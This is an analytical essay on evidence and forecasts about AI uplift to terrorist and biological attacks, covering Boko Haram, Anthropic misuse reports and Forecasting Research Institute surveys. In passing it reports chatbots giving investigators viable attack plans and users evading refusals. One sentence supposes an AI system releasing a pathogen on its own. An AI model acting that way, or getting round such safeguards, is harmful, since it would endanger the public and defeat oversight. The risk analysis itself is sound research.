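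The best evidence that AI has made a terrorist group more effective comes from 27 former members of Boko Haram. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that they told a researcher the group had used AI to make its bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn to arm drones. They were speaking from memory and may give AI too much credit, and nobody has compared the group's attacks before and after it began using AI. Islamic State had learned to arm drones without chatbots, so AI was not essential for that. But the former members describe steady help across many tasks, which is most useful to a group with several weaknesses.

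None of this had involved mass-casualty weapons. The Decoder reported that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", though some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, so a lack of available help probably does not explain why AI had not been used for such weapons.

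Anthropic's report covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Its five biological cases all involve working scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Some studied dangerous viruses and others toxins. In one case, Anthropic judged that its model had given only limited help, mainly clerical, partly because its filters had confined the researcher to weaker models. In another, a model drafted a complete grant application for a user in about an hour. Anthropic says the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of state-linked research that could serve either defence or attack.

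The absence of a terrorist from those five cases is not reassuring, because Anthropic presents them as examples rather than a full list. Even a full list would probably include no terrorists at Righetti's baseline rate of 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. If a quarter of the people making those attempts used Claude, Anthropic would expect about 0.5 cases in nine months and would have a 61% chance of seeing none.

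The same report describes a much larger change in computer crime. Anthropic says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between individuals and state-backed teams. Lone operators ran campaigns against many victims that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, the levelling that Karnofsky and Amodei imagined has already happened in one field. Computer crime is a poor guide to laboratory work, though, because an attacker can do nearly all of it on a computer, where models can carry out the steps themselves.

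### The first sign of a changed rate

A change in the rate of biological attacks would show up very late in death counts, because years without deaths are weak evidence about the rate. Attempts are more common, so a change in them should show up sooner, though how much sooner depends on which attempts one counts.

The table below shows the chance that a doubling of the rate would stand out, meaning that the count would reach a level the old rate produces less than 5% of the time. The old rates come from Righetti's cases and Binder's database.

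| Events counted | Past rate per year | A doubling stands out after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals seeking a biological agent other than a toxin | 0.43 | 6% | 27% |
| All biological plots and attacks | 3.8 | 48% | 97% |
| All CBRN plots and attacks, recent years | at most 9.5 | 79% | over 99% |

The events that would reveal a change fastest are the least like the attack people fear. The total number of CBRN events might double because one side in a war uses chemicals, and referrals from AI companies could also inflate the counts. These percentages are also too optimistic because they assume that events occur independently, whereas the record contains surges by single groups.

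How far plotters get is a better measure to watch than how many there are. In Active Site's trial, AI helped people get further before it produced any visible rise in the number who finished. If it does the same for attackers, untrained people would at first fail at a later stage than they used to. Police would find more plotters who had completed part of the laboratory work and fewer who had only collected documents.

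On Righetti's inputs, such evidence could be strong. At his baseline, about 2.6 people a year without a PhD make a serious attempt, and one would succeed in the laboratory about every 140 years. In his AI scenario, one would succeed about every six years. Finding one person without a PhD who had succeeded in the laboratory would therefore favour the AI scenario by roughly 24 to 1. An epidemic would favour it by only about 7 to 1, because a skilled biologist could have caused one without AI.

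The type of agent also matters. Binder's thirteen years of data include no biological attack or attempt involving anything other than a toxin, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit for such events at about 0.23 a year. Even at that rate, the chance of two such attempts in the same year would be only about 2%, so two would strongly suggest that something had changed, though not necessarily because of AI. Investigators would still have to establish whether the plotters had relied on a model and what they could have done without one.

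Many of these signs would never become public. If biological attempts are as well hidden as ricin attempts may be, researchers would see only a few in a hundred. Police forces and AI companies would see more. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary science. A single count can't show a trend, but a company could measure whether the number of people asking about causing mass deaths was rising by searching for them every few months under the same rules. It would have to report the figure per user, since the number of chatbot users is also growing.

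## Superforecasters and domain experts on catastrophic biological risk from AI

Biological attempts are hard to count, so many published estimates of the risk from AI come from asking people what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has run three studies that put the same questions to superforecasters and specialists. The specialists usually gave higher figures, but the gap varied by question. The two groups gave similar estimates for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths in a single year, but their estimates for human extinction from an engineered disease differed a hundredfold.

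### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, eight of the 14 were graduate students, and the Institute found some of its experts through organisations that study threats to human survival. The table gives the median forecasts about disease up to 2100.

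| Outcome by 2100 | Engineered disease: superforecasters | Engineered disease: biorisk experts | Natural disease: superforecasters | Natural disease: biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of people die within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

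The first row comes from the tournament. The Institute asked about the other two outcomes only in separate surveys, because it feared that written arguments about them would spread dangerous ideas. By the final survey, only seven biorisk experts were still answering, along with 73 superforecasters.

For engineered diseases, the experts' figure is about 2.6 times the superforecasters' in the first row, nearly four times in the second and 100 times in the last. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but the experts seem to think about one in three engineered catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 80 for the superforecasters. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst outbreak could get. The attacks in Righetti's model kill 2.5 million people on average, which is well below the threshold for even the first row.

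Tournament participants also forecast how many times non-state attackers would kill at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon by 2050. The median biorisk expert expected two such attacks and the median superforecaster one, or about 7% and 3.6% a year. As far as anyone knows, no such attack has ever happened, and fifty years without one put the upper limit at about 6% a year. The experts' forecast makes sense only if they expected conditions to change. The superforecasters apparently expected this too, since their rate is about twice what Laplace's rule would give.

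For attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, the order reversed. The median expert expected none by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 0.038, or one in about 740 years. The experts' zero is hard to reconcile with their 10% chance that an engineered disease kills more than 1% of humanity, or some 80 million people, by 2100. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular causes. The experts may also have had other causes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. Because so few experts answered, the mismatch could also be due to chance in who replied.

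*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless uses these forecasts as its "gold standard" for biological catastrophes, because they come from many people with good track records who had heard expert arguments and had an incentive to be accurate. Little else of the kind existed in 2023, so the choice was reasonable. But the experts' figures for the worst outcomes come from seven people.

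### The 2025 survey

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), the Institute recruited a stronger panel of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, apparently the same people whose answers Righetti used for some of his inputs. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then answered again, assuming that AI had reached one of 13 levels of ability by early 2026.

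| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Superforecasters and domain experts gave similar answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The hundredfold gap between the two groups in 2022 did not reappear, probably because the question concerned a much smaller disaster and a nearer date.

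The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The 0.4% forecast assumes much stricter rules, under which AI companies keep their most capable models private and stop users from getting round the built-in refusals, and major economies make DNA companies check both customers and orders.

The median respondent thought AI would not match the top team on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. But the Institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the experts' risk estimate should then have risen to 1.5%.

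The estimate apparently did not rise. When the Institute surveyed 77 people for its next study, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Others may have decided, once a model passed the test, that it was a worse guide to danger than they had thought. People may also overstate how much they would change their minds, since a question about a hypothetical breakthrough invites a large change. The panels were not identical, so the comparison can't separate these explanations, but it is a good reason to discount forecasts of what the risk would be if AI gained a particular ability.

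### Predicting the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial allowed a more direct check of both groups' forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which the Institute published in April 2026, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the trial's result with the median predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasters and experts predicted what share of novices would complete the trial's three core tasks, with and without AI.

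| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest on both counts. Of the 15 people with the most accurate forecasts across 12 questions, 10 were superforecasters and none was a virologist.

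The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet group, and comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.239 and 0.727. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, the three groups kept the same order more than three-quarters of the time, so the order is probably right. But it comes from a single trial, in which anyone who expected novices to do poorly would have forecast well.

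The virologists were also wrong mostly about novices, not AI. They expected nearly a third of untrained people to finish without AI help, more than four times the real share. But the gain they expected from AI, as a ratio, was the smallest in the table and therefore the closest to the result. It was also close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. Because the size of the gain determines how much AI raises the risk, the virologists' poor performance is little reason to distrust them on that point.

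Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. There are reasons why such a surprising result might change estimates only slightly. Much of the risk does not depend on novices, and the trial may have understated what a determined person could do. For example, the trial's co-author notes in the article for METR that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

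The Institute also asked how people would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found larger effects. If 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the internet group, a fivefold uplift, the median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Both answers roughly fit a formula in which 0.2% of the risk is unrelated to novices and the other 0.1% grows in proportion to their success, which gives 0.7% for a fivefold increase and 1.2% for a tenfold one.

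On this reading, respondents attributed about a third of today's risk to novices. In Righetti's baseline, people without a PhD account for almost the same share, but the match may be a coincidence because his model leaves out states and accidents.

After seeing the results, respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. The formula then gives a risk of about 0.4% in 2030. So the low estimates depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve at helping beginners.

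### Accidents count too

All of these figures for 2028 cover more than terrorism. Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include accidental laboratory escapes as well as deliberate releases, and the 2025 survey used the same phrase. The 0.3% is not directly comparable with Righetti's 0.15%, which covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups and counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people.

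Counting accidents could also raise the historical rate. Many virologists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Estimates of its death toll run to several hundred thousand. If it counts, there has been one human-caused outbreak on this scale in about fifty years, or 2% a year, which is about seven times the median forecast. Respondents may have given a lower number because they doubted the cause or believed that laboratories have since become safer.

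The mixture also hides part of AI's effect. Suppose that half of the 0.3% comes from accidents and that AI does not change them. The rise to 0.7% under a fivefold uplift would then mean that the risk of a deliberate release went from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly a fourfold increase instead of a little over double. (AI could also cause accidents by bringing more amateurs into laboratory work, which would narrow the difference.)

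### Why the groups differ

The usual explanation is that superforecasters start from the base rate of similar events and adjust from there, while experts think through how an attacker could do it, see the steps becoming cheaper and easier, and find the outcome plausible.

Most forecasters on the 2022 teams counted only confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons, so most of their questions had a base rate of zero. Some wanted to include attempts, or cases where a group would have used such a weapon if it could have got one. Many doubted that these weapons have much strategic value. However, most teams thought technology would increase the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen, and several forecasters thought making one would be easier than defending against it. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a virus that is both deadly and contagious enough.

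The teams mixed superforecasters and experts, so these arguments can't be neatly assigned to either group. The forecasts for natural diseases also don't fit the usual explanation that superforecasters stay closer to base rates. Several teams noted that past epidemics implied a 20% to 24% chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, while the experts' was 8.14%. Superforecasters departed further from the base rate mostly because they expected better medicine to reduce the risk. They may rely less on history than on an expectation that things will turn out undramatically.

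Selection probably explains part of the gap between superforecasters and domain experts. People who expect engineered pandemics are more likely to work on preventing them, and recruiting through organisations concerned with human survival would add to the effect. Williams says the Institute would expect its biorisk experts to be more worried than, say, people at an ordinary conference on global health security.

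The gap also appears outside biology. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, said the tournament's median forecast of human extinction by 2100 from all causes was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. People who worried about one danger tended to worry about others, which he thought might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. He also said that researchers do not know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, so the numbers could be too high or too low.

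Four months of debate did little to close the gap between superforecasters and domain experts, though participants were rewarded for sharing their best arguments. Superforecasters cut their estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered disease about tenfold during the tournament, while the experts' estimate rose slightly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a forecast is too distant for the result to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

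In a later project, 22 participants looked for near-term events that would settle such a dispute. They disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity or do comparable damage by 2100, with one side putting the probability at 25% and the other at 0.1%. The best question they found would narrow that gap by only about one percentage point by 2030. The two sides gave similar chances of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, 40% and 30%, so they disagreed mainly about timing.

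The biological studies are more encouraging because the range of respondents' risk estimates narrowed noticeably after they saw the trial's results. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may simply have moved towards the group's view.

### Whose record is better

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules do well when unlikely events don't happen or quantities change slowly, as in many of these questions. They would do badly on the kind of sudden change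 that people fear from AI.

The record is worst on AI itself. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
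| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. This is the best argument for trusting the experts over the superforecasters on AI and biology. Someone who expects little change will probably be late to see a danger that depends on a capability that doesn't exist yet.

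The same habit helped superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide as it did, and experts expected about 60 times as much. People who know a technology well may see how it could succeed more easily than what will delay it, which would also explain why virologists expected so many novices to finish the trial.

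Respondents underestimated how soon AI models would do well on written virology tests, but overestimated how much the models would help beginners in a laboratory. Correcting only the first of these known errors would make a risk estimate too high, and correcting only the second would make it too low. Both errors could affect the forecast that 11% of novices will succeed in 2030.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In a later survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment organises superforecasters, so it has a stake in defending their reputation, but the dates are still the reverse of the usual pattern. Even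 2028 may prove late. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

So far, accuracy on short-run questions has not shown whose long-run estimates to believe. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk for any danger. In the trial study, the 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately put the risk for 2028 at 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole panel, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold range.

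Jackson and colleagues report that some risk modellers would like to supplement or replace human experts with language models simulating them, because human experts are scarce and expensive, and few understand both AI and the field at risk. In promising early results, the simulated estimates correlate well with those of human experts. For biological attacks, this agreement is a weak test, because the human experts disagree with one another and there has been no attack to check their estimates against.
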